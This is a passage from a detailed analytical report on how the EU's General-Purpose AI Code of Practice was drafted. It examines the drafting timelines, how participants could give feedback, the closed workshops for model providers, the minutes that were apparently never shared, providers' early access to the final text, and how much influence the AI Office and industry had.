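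Some chairs have discussed the drafting publicly despite the rule. The co-chair for copyright has described the process in some detail, drawing on public documents and his own experience. Schaake appeared on a Washington think tank's podcast in September 2025. According to the episode description of The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake* (2025), she discussed the drafting of the Act and the Code, then how the Code helps companies comply and which risks the Act addresses. The part on drafting lasted about 12 minutes. The other chairs seem to have said little publicly about how they worked.

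The drafts show what changed between November 2024 and July 2025, but not who asked for a change, which of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs opposed it or what persuaded them. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, called for the AI Office and the Code's architects to report publicly on how they had designed it. The chairs would need the AI Office's permission to contribute to a detailed report of that kind.

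The Commission expects to review the Code at least every two years, so the first reviews will probably take place before most of the people who wrote it can speak freely about what went wrong the first time.

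## How meetings and written comments fed the drafts

The chairs wrote the Code in a series of drafts. The AI Office sent each draft to all participants, and each working group met online to discuss it. The chairs then summarised those discussions for the whole Plenary. Participants also commented in writing through an online form, and the chairs used the comments and discussions to write the next draft.

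The AI Office had planned this cycle in July 2024, before it appointed the chairs. According to the European Commission, participants could comment during each meeting "or within two weeks in writing", and a closing Plenary would follow in April 2025. The kick-off Plenary took place in September, as planned, but the drafts then began to fall behind schedule.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
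|---|---|---|---|
| Planned publication | Week of 4 November 2024 | Mid-December 2024 | Week of 17 February 2025 |
| Actual publication | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 |
| Working group meetings | 18–21 November | 13–17 January 2025 | Week of 17 March |
| Summary Plenary | 22 November | 27 January | 28 March |
| Written comments due | 28 November | 15 January | 30 March |
| Days participants had to comment | 14 | 27 | 19 |
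| Days from then to the next text | 21 | 55 | 102 (final Code) |

The first planned date comes from the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The first draft came out about a week later, and by then the Commission expected the closing Plenary in May, according to its *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The only long delay before April 2025 was to the third draft, which was about three weeks late.

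### The first round

The 36-page first draft came out on a Thursday and the first working group met the following Monday, so its members had one working day and a weekend to read the draft. The other groups met over the next three days, and on Friday the chairs reported to the Plenary. The form for written comments stayed open until noon the following Thursday, which gave participants almost a week after the meetings to respond.

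The technology trade association CCIA Europe complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that stakeholders had "only 10 days" to respond. The official dates give 14 days, ten of them working days, so both figures are fair. Each organisation could submit only one answer, and its contact person had to collect the views of its representatives in every working group. A federation that also wanted to consult its national members had to do so in the same ten working days.

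In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had had "insufficient time" for detailed proposals, and they added open questions to show where they wanted help. This was a sensible use of an early draft because participants could argue about the Code's direction before the chairs had settled the wording. However, lawyers and engineers who wanted to check specific rules had to wait for the next version.

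### The feedback form

The European Commission sent participants a form that covered the draft measure by measure. For each one, respondents could choose a rating, explain it, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. They could skip anything outside their field and attach documents at the end.

The form had 47 text boxes for the copyright rules, which took up about three pages of the draft. Each box had room for 2,000 characters, so a writers' association that filled them all would have sent the chairs around 15,000 words. The boxes on the list of systemic risks allowed 500 characters, which gave participants about 80 words to explain, for example, how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Office may have set a lower limit there because the systemic risk rules had many more measures.

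A more serious weakness was that the ratings did not let respondents say whether a measure was too weak or too strict. They could choose only between removing it, editing it substantially, editing it lightly and leaving it more or less alone. A campaign group that wanted a much tougher rule and a company that wanted a much softer one would both have asked for substantial editing. The ratings could show the chairs which measures were unpopular, but the chairs had to read the text boxes to find out why.

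Some questions were only for model providers, such as which parts of the documentation would be costliest to produce and what the companies already published or recorded internally. Only the companies could answer these, and the chairs needed the answers to judge what the rules would cost. But downstream providers and authors got no comparable questions about what they would lose if the companies disclosed less.

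The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). That is about one for every three people in the Plenary, a good response given the length of the form and the limit of one submission per organisation. The chairs had 21 calendar days between the deadline and the second draft, which works out to about 17 submissions a day. During that time they also presented their work to the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament.

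CCIA doubted that anyone could properly review hundreds of responses "within two weeks". Going by the dates, the chairs had three weeks, but in that time they also had to write a new draft almost twice as long as the old one. They could divide the reading by subject, and the AI Office had hired consultants to support the process, but the chairs still can't have had long to weigh each suggestion.

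In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had focused on clarifications and essential details because time was short. They also said that the feedback had led to "substantial changes", which is believable given how much the second draft differs from the first. But they warned participants not to read too much into any single passage, since new elements might later be removed and they might not yet have got to the unchanged ones.

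### Two more rounds

Participants had 27 days to comment on the second draft, nearly twice as long as on the first, but the period ran from 19 December to 15 January. CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, had already called it "unreasonable" to expect comments over the end-of-year holidays.

The order of events was also worse than in the first round. Working Group 3 met on Monday 13 January, the transparency half of Working Group 1 on Tuesday, and Working Group 2 on Wednesday 15 January, the day the form for written comments closed. Working Group 4 and the copyright half of Working Group 1 met after the deadline, on Thursday and Friday. A publishers' association therefore had to finish its comments on the copyright rules two days before it could hear the chairs discuss them. Everyone had to comment before the summary Plenary on 27 January.

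The Commission had announced both the deadline and the meeting dates on 19 December, so this was not an accident. Extending the deadline by a week would have let every group meet first. The early deadline gave the chairs more time before the third draft, then due in mid-February, but they later took three extra weeks anyway.

After the deadline, the chairs were still free to meet anyone who asked. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records 11 meetings that Alexander Peukert, the co-chair for copyright, had about the second draft between 16 January and 26 February, all after the form had closed. At least six were with AI or software companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. He also met Getty Images, the German press agency dpa, a society of copyright scholars and the Open Future Foundation, which campaigns for open access to knowledge.

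These private meetings gave participants a second chance to comment, and a better one than the form because the co-chair could answer. Rightsholders and campaigners got some of the meetings. But participants had to know that they could ask for one, and an organisation with one person following the whole process would have found it harder to prepare than a company with a policy department.

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February. Euronews (2025) reported that the experts had pushed the date back to reflect feedback. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office had not kept them informed and that the draft arrived without notice. Both accounts could be true if the chairs postponed the draft without giving participants a new date. The chairs had 55 days to address comments on the second draft instead of a little over 30, so the delay probably helped them more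 than it hurt others.

An executive summary and an interactive website made the new draft easier to read. But in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission promised specific dates for the discussions only "as soon as possible", and the working groups met the following week. Its timeline puts the summary Plenary on Friday 28 March. Comments were due that Sunday, so anyone who learned something at the Plenary had a weekend to write it up. This was the last scheduled round of comments, and the chairs had just reorganised the text into four documents.

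The Commission put the total number of written submissions at more than 1,600. If that total includes the 427 answers to the initial consultation and the 354 comments on the first draft, over 800 came in later. Participants evidently still thought it worthwhile to comment, even though many were complaining about the process by then.

### What a meeting was like

In its announcement of the first draft, reposted by the European Office of Cyprus as *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission said that a "balanced set of stakeholders" would speak at the working group meetings and that everyone else could express their views "in interactive ways" and put questions to the chairs. After the meetings, it reported that participants had given verbal feedback, asked questions and answered the chairs' questions in polls.

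Participants who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory described the same meetings less favourably. They had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool for polls and questions, where other participants could vote for them. The organisers normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or send comments during the meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, said they could only react to speakers with emojis.

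A few participants did get to speak, but they had to apply for a slot. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the deadline to apply sometimes came before the AI Office had shared the document to be discussed.

The two accounts mostly agree on what happened. "Interactive ways" seems to have meant votes, polls and emojis, and the Commission left out how little most people could say. Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, so its choice of details is not neutral. It relied partly on anonymous sources, but van der Geest gave her account under her own name. The claim by some sources that the organisers would sometimes "side-step" controversial questions is harder to check. It could mean that the organisers skipped the questions or just that they gave vague answers.

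Some of these limits were unavoidable. If 250 people in an online meeting each speak for two minutes, the meeting lasts more than eight hours. Voting on questions is a reasonable way to choose among hundreds of them. The ban on chat is harder to justify by the size of the meeting, because people can type at the same time. The AI Office may have wanted to avoid arguments it could not moderate, but the ban also prevented participants from answering each other or finding out who agreed with them.

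Voting also favoured questions that mattered to large groups. A question about how authors could opt out of AI training, for example, had a good chance of reaching the top ten. A technical question about one model security measure might get few votes even if it mattered just as much to the quality of the text. Groups that could agree on a question beforehand also had an advantage, which is one reason the missing list of individual participants was a practical problem.

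After Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any favouritism and said that everyone had used the same channels and had an equal chance to take part (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This seems to be true of the Plenary and the working groups, where a large company and a small charity used the same form and the same Slido page. It is not true of the process as a whole, because only providers had their own workshops from the start.

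### Whether a comment could be traced to a change

The chairs do not appear to have published any responses to individual submissions, or any general account of which proposals they rejected and why. A participant who had asked for a change to the first draft in November could still read the new draft in March to see whether the wording had changed, and listen to the chairs at the summary Plenary.

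She could not read the other submissions either. According to the form, all responses would be kept confidential. That was sensible for company secrets, but the AI Office could have let respondents choose whether to make their responses public, as public consultations often do. Some organisations published their own comments, including CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group in Brussels, which posted its submission on the first draft online. But these published comments do not show everything the chairs received or how common any view was.

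The drafts were hard to compare because the chairs changed the structure each time. The first draft had 22 measures, the second had 21 commitments and the third had 18, with different numbering. The safety section of the third draft included summaries of what had changed, but they did not identify whose comments had prompted a change.

One example is the dispute over robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated programs which pages to stay away from. The first draft had a measure requiring AI companies to respect it. Authors' groups objected to relying on it so heavily because many authors do not control the websites where their work appears. In the open letter *Not fit for purpose* (2025), the European Writers' Council and federations of translators and journalists complained that the third draft still favoured robots.txt over other ways of opting out, despite their "repeated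 concrete examples and reasoned objections".

The chairs may have had good reasons. Robots.txt is simple, widely used and easy for machines to read, and the draft did ask companies to make best efforts to respect other methods. But the authors had made the same argument several times without learning whether the chairs disagreed with it, thought it outside their powers or had not had time for it. If they had known, they could have answered the chairs' objection instead of repeating their comment.

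Feedback on performance indicators also had no visible effect, because the chairs dropped the indicators from the third draft. The feedback form for the first draft had asked respondents to propose an indicator for every measure, and in the second draft the chairs strongly encouraged comments on the indicators they had included.

Outsiders have sometimes tried to trace changes in the text back to whoever asked for them. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should not be on the mandatory list of systemic risks. In the third draft, the chairs had moved this risk to a list for companies to consider. The change is suspiciously close to what the companies wanted, but their papers were addressed to member states, and the chairs could have reached the same view from other submissions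 or on their own. It is impossible to tell whether the companies influenced the change, because the submissions are confidential and no reasons were published.

The AI Office did better with the template for summaries of training data, which it was writing itself. According to the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), the office presented its approach to the copyright group on 17 January, took comments from participants until 31 January, and presented an evaluation of them on 21 March. The authors' groups disliked the template, but they at least heard that the AI industry had objected strongly to it. The European Commission also published working group minutes and a list of participants for its later code on labelling AI-generated content, so it evidently saw no general obstacle to publishing such records.

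### Complaints and a withdrawal

By spring 2025, groups that agreed on little else were complaining about the pace. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, had warned in December that the "rushed process" was about to derail and had asked for more time for participants and experts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Writers' Council, which represents authors, complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about a "rushed procedure" that it called "highly inappropriate". Since the two groups represent different interests, the complaint was not just a tactic of one side.

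The deadlines were harder on small organisations than on large companies. Civil society organisations often had one or two people to follow all four working groups, while a large company could assign a specialist to each group and have lawyers draft its comments. With ten working days to comment, a small organisation might have to skip some parts of the Code.

The authors' groups also objected to how the chairs described the process. In the third draft, as in the earlier ones, the chairs called the text the result of a collaborative effort involving hundreds of participants. The three federations, which represent over 550,000 authors, replied in their letter of 21 March that drafting had not been collaborative with rightsholders at all. They wrote that the AI Office should not use their participation to give the Code legitimacy unless the text improved substantially.

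The federations had a point about the word "collaborative". Hundreds of people contributed, but 13 people decided what to do with their comments, which is closer to a consultation. The evidence is weaker for the federations' main complaint, that the chairs had ignored their feedback, because the chairs may have read the comments carefully and rejected them.

Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, left the process on 2 April, three days after comments on the third draft closed. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports that it left because, in its view, the draft had no safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry had an "overwhelming influence in the process". Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code did not contain a single concrete provision against the dangers AI poses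 to access to reliable information, and added, "We have not been heard" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

Its first reason was about the Code's content, and a perfectly run process could have produced the same result. The timing also limited the withdrawal's effect, because the last scheduled chance to comment in writing had already passed. But it removed a well-known name from the Commission's list of participants, which was probably the most effective protest still available.

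Other civil society groups considered leaving but stayed. One representative, speaking anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory, worried that staying would let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but feared that the Code would become even weaker if they left.

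## The separate workshops for model providers and the complaint of privileged access

Much of the anger about industry influence concerned meetings that most participants could not attend. Model providers belonged to the Plenary and the working groups like everyone else, but also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European AI Office was open about this from the start, describing providers in its July 2024 call as the Code's "main addressees" and promising them a workshop in every drafting round.

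### Who was invited, and when they met

Only companies that had joined the Plenary as providers were invited to the workshops. A firm that only built products on other companies' models did not qualify, however large it was. Neither did a trade association, even if it had providers among its members.

The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the first draft came out. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* that the AI Office had invited companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta to this closed-door meeting. The agenda in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) had one part on systemic risk and another on transparency and copyright. The chairs would lead the discussion and could base their questions on providers' responses to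 the public consultation. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The chairs could therefore ask a provider what it had meant in its submission, or why it thought a measure would not work. Writers' associations, consumer groups and academics had answered the same questionnaire, but the AI Office does not seem to have arranged any meetings to discuss their answers. Apart from the opening Plenary, these groups' first scheduled meetings with the chairs began on 18 November, when they already had a draft to react to.

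When the first draft came out, the European Commission named two sources for it, the public consultation and this workshop. A summary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released*, mentioned contributions from providers but not the consultation. This omission understates the consultation's role, though outsiders cannot tell how much weight the chairs gave each source. Because the chairs left many questions open in the first draft, the October workshop probably affected the general direction more than any exact rule.

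After October, the workshops followed the drafts.

| Text under discussion | Provider workshop | Schedule for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 23 October 2024 | Consultation closed 18 September; no working group meetings until 18 November |
| First draft | Between mid-November and mid-December 2024 | Working groups 18–21 November; comments due 28 November |
| Second draft | Week of 20 January 2025 | Working groups 13–17 January; comments due 15 January |
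| Third draft | Week of 24 March 2025 | Working groups the week before; comments due 30 March |

The second of these dates is an inference. The European Commission counted the March workshops as the fourth in its timeline, so there must have been one between October and January, when the chairs were discussing the first draft.

The January timing favoured providers most. They met the chairs after every working group had finished and the form for written comments had closed. A company could hear what authors or campaigners said about the second draft in the working groups, then respond the following week in a meeting that the authors and campaigners could not attend. Other participants could ask for a private meeting with a chair during those weeks, but none was scheduled for them. The providers' advantage was smaller in March because everyone could still comment in writing after the provider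 workshops.

The AI Office does not seem to have published a list of the companies it invited. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the "reported list" in an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The list also included OpenAI, Anthropic, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the French company Mistral AI and the Finnish company Silo AI. The investigation mentions SoftBank, a Japanese company, when discussing the American firms, so the count of 15 is slightly too high if it includes SoftBank.

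The list also shows only who was invited, so the share of American companies in any one meeting could have been higher or lower. Nearly half is unsurprising, because American companies developed most of the leading models. The invitees did not all want the same thing from the Code. Hugging Face, for example, depends on open models, which are exempt from some of the Act's duties.

### The missing minutes

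The AI Office had a reasonable answer to the worry about closed meetings. In the July 2024 call, it promised to write minutes and share them with everyone in the Plenary. It repeated the promise in its October notice of the first workshop, but described the minutes as "high-level", which suggests a summary with little detail. In December the European Commission wrote that it had taken minutes at the workshops and would share them with all Plenary participants. The March 2025 version of the Commission's web page on the process said that the AI Office "is ensuring transparency into these discussions", but did not mention minutes.

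Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants still had not received any by the end of April. By then, four rounds of workshops had taken place and the last scheduled deadline for written comments had passed.

These sources were anonymous, but if their claim is wrong, the Commission could easily disprove it by pointing to the minutes. Its spokesperson rejected the investigation's general conclusion but, as far as the press reported, did not mention the minutes. There is also no sign that the AI Office released them later.

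It is hard to think of a good reason for this. If the December statement was accurate, the minutes already existed, so lack of time explains little. Protecting company secrets is not a strong reason either, because the AI Office had promised only a high-level summary and, under the Chatham House rule, would not have named speakers. Perhaps the providers objected, or the AI Office wanted to check the text with them first and never finished. The European Commission published minutes for its later code on labelling AI-generated content, but those covered working group meetings with many kinds of participants, so the comparison is not exact.

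The minutes mattered for the quality of the Code as well as for fairness. Suppose several providers told the chairs in January that a certain safety test would cost too much to run before every release. An academic who had run similar tests might have known a cheaper method, but she could not have suggested it without knowing the companies had raised the problem. The chairs had to judge such claims themselves or ask around privately.

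### What the April 2025 investigation found

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April, while the chairs were working on the final version. They had interviewed insiders and obtained lobby papers, including confidential ones by Meta, Google and Microsoft. They asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no reply by publication.

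The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had used them to get a weaker Code. The claim of structural advantages rests mainly on the workshops, the missing minutes and the limits on speaking in the Plenary. The investigation also covers the business ties of the AI Office's contractors. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups later complained to the European Ombudsman about those ties.

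The evidence on access is fairly good, because the Commission had announced most of it in its own notices. But the participants whom the investigation interviewed and quoted by name come from civil society, think tanks and authors' groups, and none of them describes a provider workshop from the inside. The investigation therefore gives a lot of detail about who was kept out but very little about what the companies told the chairs.

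Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, who was interviewed for the investigation, was less critical than its report. He said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, although the Act did not require this, and gave model providers direct access to the chairs. This fits the events of summer 2024, when the AI Office dropped a plan that would have given providers a much larger role than the workshops did.

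Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the European Commission said the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream industry to additional workshops. The civil society workshop took place, but participants found it too late to be of much use. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said providers had many workshops while civil society had "only one at the end", where they learned that only minor changes were still possible.

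The spring workshop for civil society was late but better than nothing, and the chairs may have arranged it because they had noticed the imbalance. But the AI Office could have offered one in October, when it was already arranging a meeting for about 30 companies. A second workshop would have taken each chair perhaps a day. Choosing whom to invite would have been harder, because civil society groups and rightsholders far outnumbered providers and a workshop with 200 people would have been another working group meeting, though the chairs evidently found a way to do it in the spring.

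Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in the denial Kroet reported that everyone had used the same channels. But the Commission's own notice of the October workshop presented the workshops as an extra channel for providers. The Commission would have been more convincing if it had admitted this difference in access and defended it.

### Early access to the final text

The complaints became more serious in June, when the dispute turned to access to the text itself. The Commission had published the first three drafts, so until then everyone could comment on the same version. On 24 June, *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies developing general-purpose models had received a new, streamlined draft. The latest public version was more than three months old.

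Six days later, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving privileged access to "a small number of leading US companies". It alleged that these companies had been given bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had been the Commission's director responsible for fundamental rights and had retired that year. Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a non-profit that had signed a civil society letter criticising the third draft.

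The charge about meetings is the weaker one, because other participants also met the chairs privately. If Nemitz and Oueslati meant meetings with Commission officials, those are common in Brussels, including for campaign groups. Exclusive access to the text is more troubling. Someone with only the March draft may spend days arguing against a sentence the chairs have already deleted, while a company with the June draft can concentrate on what is still in it.

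Nemitz and Oueslati did not name the companies or explain how they knew. In July a group of MEPs complained to the Commission that "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" while Parliament was not consulted, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This complaint gives the charge some support, but it may not be independent confirmation, because "reportedly" suggests the MEPs were relying on press reports, perhaps Bertuzzi's.

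The accounts also disagree about who had early access to the text. Nemitz and Oueslati mentioned a few American companies, Bertuzzi companies developing general-purpose models, and the MEPs most providers. If the MEPs were right, early access separated providers from other participants, as the workshops did, and European providers probably benefited too. It would be much harder for the Commission to justify favouring a few American firms over Mistral.

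Companies then attended another workshop in early July. According to an internal document described in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* (Kroet, 2025), it would cover the final Code and the "benefits of signing the Code". A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists a provider workshop and a joint closing event, apparently on 2 and 3 July. In *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that took part in the Plenary, objected that the workshops would present copyright provisions that nobody had circulated before. It did not specify which provisions. All three drafts had rules on copyright, so the complaint was probably about new wording.

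Publication followed on 10 July. If Bertuzzi's report is right, providers had seen a near-final version at least 16 days before the public did.

The Commission does not appear to have answered this charge publicly. Regnier's denial came about two months earlier and concerned the workshops. The Commission could have argued that it made sense to ask the companies whether they could accept the text, since a Code that no large provider would sign would have been close to useless. It could have added that the Code had to be finished before 2 August and that another round of comments from a thousand people might have taken weeks. The July 2024 call had even planned for providers to say whether they intended to use the Code, but at a closing Plenary with the other participants present. The time pressure is a good reason for not inviting more comments from everyone, but a much weaker one for not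 letting everyone read the text.

### The case for treating providers differently

The legal case for the workshops starts with Article 56(3) of the Act, under which providers "participate" and other stakeholders "support". Lawyers normally assume that different words in a law have different meanings. The Commission relied on this article when it announced the first workshop.

Article 56 permits the workshops but does not require them, and it does not bar the AI Office from inviting other stakeholders to similar meetings. The AI Office itself did not keep to the article's distinction between participating in the drafting and supporting it. Its call "to participate in the drawing-up" of the Code was addressed to everyone, from model providers to civil society organisations, and a campaigner who read that title could reasonably have expected to participate on the same terms as providers. The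 article also lists national authorities alongside providers, so it does not give companies a status that public bodies lack.

A stronger argument for the separate workshops is that only providers have to carry out the duties the Code explains, and only they can sign it. If the chairs misunderstood how companies train and test their models, providers would have to either follow a code that contained the mistake or refuse to sign. A government drafting fire safety rules for tunnels would talk to the engineers who build them, and few people would object to a meeting with only the engineers.

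The comparison has limits, because many of the duties are meant to benefit people other than the model providers. Downstream providers depend on the documentation, and authors depend on the copyright policy. Neither group can sign the Code, but a badly written one would affect them both.

Technical knowledge may be the strongest argument for the separate workshops, at least for the safety rules. Frontier companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, such as how long an evaluation takes, which security measures slow down research and what happens to a model between training and release. The chairs included respected computer scientists, but most of them worked at universities and research institutes. Without the companies, they could easily have written rules that looked sensible but were impossible to follow. The argument is weaker for copyright. Engineers can explain how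 a web crawler reads an opt-out, but much of that dispute was about what companies owe to authors, a question on which engineers have no special expertise.

Secrecy is a less convincing reason for the workshops. About 30 competitors received invitations to the same meetings, and a company would be unlikely to describe its unreleased models or security weaknesses in front of its rivals. It needed a private meeting with a chair to discuss those.

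Another part of the defence is that such private meetings were open to anyone who asked. The co-chair for copyright met rightsholders and campaigners as well as AI companies. The imbalance was therefore smaller than the workshops alone suggest. But a private meeting normally involved one or a few of the chairs, while a workshop brought providers together with the chairs of all four groups, and providers could use both.

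In January 2025, Google made the opposite complaint, that other stakeholders outweighed model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only a "superficial reading" could support this. That seems a little unfair, because Google was right about the numbers. In a working group where participants voted on which questions the chairs should answer, several hundred other people could easily outvote 30 companies. If those meetings had been the providers' only contact with the chairs, they would often have been unable to ask about the rules they had to follow.

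Google's complaint is therefore a decent argument for holding the workshops. But the AI Office had invited developers to at least two of them by January, so the complaint does not show that developers were worse off overall.

Together, these arguments justify separate meetings with providers, but they do little to justify keeping the minutes from everyone else or showing the late draft only to providers. Providers could have explained their technical problems just as well if other participants had later read a summary.

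### Whether better access led to more influence

Unequal access does not prove unequal influence. A company can attend every workshop without persuading anyone, and it can also skip them all and still get what it wants because a government takes up its cause. Nobody has published evidence that a provider asked for a change at a workshop and that the chairs made the change because of it, which is what it would take to prove that the workshops gave providers influence.

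The most specific evidence in the April investigation is two confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the mandatory list of systemic risks to a weaker one. The chairs moved it in the third draft. A company would then have to assess this risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

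The papers prove that both companies wanted this change, and the identical wording makes it very unlikely that they wrote their requests separately. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated their positions. That is the natural reading, though both could have copied a passage from a trade association. Sharing text like this is ordinary lobbying, and campaign groups do it whenever they sign a joint letter.

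It is much harder to show that the papers caused the change. The companies had sent them to member states, and it is not known whether the chairs ever saw them. A government could have raised the point in late January, between the second and third drafts, when the chairs were due to meet national experts from the AI Board's steering group. If that is what happened, the companies succeeded by lobbying governments, and the workshops played no part. A company or charity without access to the workshops could have tried the same thing.

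The chairs also had other possible reasons. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from 16 organisations and academics who objected to the change, discusses three explanations that they had heard for it:

- The chairs wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.
- Risks to fundamental rights arise mostly when someone builds a model into a particular product, so the maker of that product can deal with them better.
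- Under the Act, a systemic risk has to come from a model's high-impact capabilities, and discrimination does not depend on those.

The Act's text gives the legal explanation some support. It defines systemic risks as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a fairly weak model can discriminate too. Someone who read that definition strictly could have moved discrimination to the other list without hearing from Google. The signatories argued against this reading because the definition also covers harm to fundamental rights, and several of the legislators who had negotiated the Act agreed with them. They may well be right, but the chairs could have sincerely read the definition the other way, so the change does not show that the companies' request caused it.

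The explanation about existing frameworks is more awkward for the chairs. According to the letter, they gave it themselves when they published the third draft. The letter cites frameworks by nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and says that all but one failed to deal seriously with human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the chairs started from these frameworks, companies affected the list of risks by publishing their own practices before anyone had written the rules, and equal access to meetings would not have changed that.

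Providers also had some influence because the Code depended on their signatures. The letter's signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to minimise the Code so that more companies would sign. Even a provider that never spoke at a workshop could exert that pressure by saying it might not sign.

In the June draft that companies saw early, the chairs had broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes, according to Bertuzzi. This was at least a step towards what the 16 signatories had asked for, and away from what Google and Microsoft wanted. It also means that more than "minor changes" were still possible after the civil society workshop, whether or not the workshop influenced them. The same draft streamlined the risk management measures, as companies had asked.

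On 9 July, a cross-party group of MEPs objected to the "last-minute removal" of public transparency measures and to weaker rules on risk assessment. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported their questions to the Commission. These changes look more suspicious than the discrimination case because, if providers were among the few people who had seen the June text, few others could have asked for specific cuts to it. But the MEPs did not say who had requested the changes. Commission officials also had views on the text, and the chairs could have made the cuts themselves.

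On the day the Code was published, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) said that it still imposed a "disproportionate burden" on providers. Andrews reported that CCIA Europe's policy manager acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler but thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. These complaints are only weak evidence that the companies lacked influence, because a trade association has good reason to complain about new rules even when it has won most of what it wanted. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who objected to the late changes, said that providers had obtained "important concessions" and that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

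The workshop minutes from January 2025 could settle part of the dispute. They might show whether any provider raised discrimination with the chairs before the chairs moved it to the weaker list, and whether the chairs were already considering the move.

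## What the AI Office, its contractors, governments and Parliament did

AI Office officials worked with the chairs throughout, while model providers had to persuade the chairs from outside. The officials had also made many of the decisions that shaped the Code before the chairs started work.

Under Article 56, the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" a code. In its July 2024 call, the Office described a larger role, writing that it "oversees and facilitates the entire drafting process". By March 2025 the European Commission was calling the Office's role "pivotal", although it published every draft as the work of independent experts. Both descriptions can be true, because officials who set the questions, pick the authors and advise them on the law can influence a text a great deal without writing it.

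### How the AI Office influenced the drafts

The chairs relied heavily on the public consultation for the first draft, and officials had written the consultation's questions. In the closed questions, respondents gave their views on measures the AI Office had listed. They could submit other ideas in an attachment, but the chairs could more easily overlook an idea in one attachment than a measure hundreds of people had supported.

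Working Group 2 had to start its list of systemic risks from an AI Office proposal. That gave officials an advantage, because a risk already on the list tends to stay there unless someone objects, while someone has to argue for adding a missing one. But the chairs did change the list between drafts.

In the second draft, the chairs also named "legal advice from the AI Office" as a key feature of the process, and the Commission's copyright unit sometimes advised them too. Most of the chairs were not lawyers, so they needed the help. But the advice came from the institution that would help judge the Code and later enforce the Act. If an official said that a measure went beyond the Act, the chairs could keep it only by risking the Code's rejection at the end. The chairs did not always draft what the Commission wanted, so the advice was not binding. None of it appears to be public, so outsiders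 cannot tell how often it changed the text.

The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, would have left some decisions to the AI Office after the chairs had finished. It required companies to sort each systemic risk into tiers and say at which tier it became unacceptable. They also had to follow AI Office guidance "where available", including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". Officials could therefore have answered one of the hardest questions in the Code, how much risk is too much, without the chairs or the Plenary.

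The Commission's political leaders also made their wishes known. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Meta and Google had criticised the Code about a week earlier. The third draft was softer in several places. For example, it no longer required companies to carry out copyright checks on datasets they got from others, only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. The chairs may have had other reasons for the changes, but they probably knew what the commissioner wanted.

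### The information box

In the second draft, the AI Office inserted an "information box" under the commitment on the list of systemic risks, suggesting that much of this material might belong in its own guidelines instead of the Code. The chairs did not present this passage as their own.

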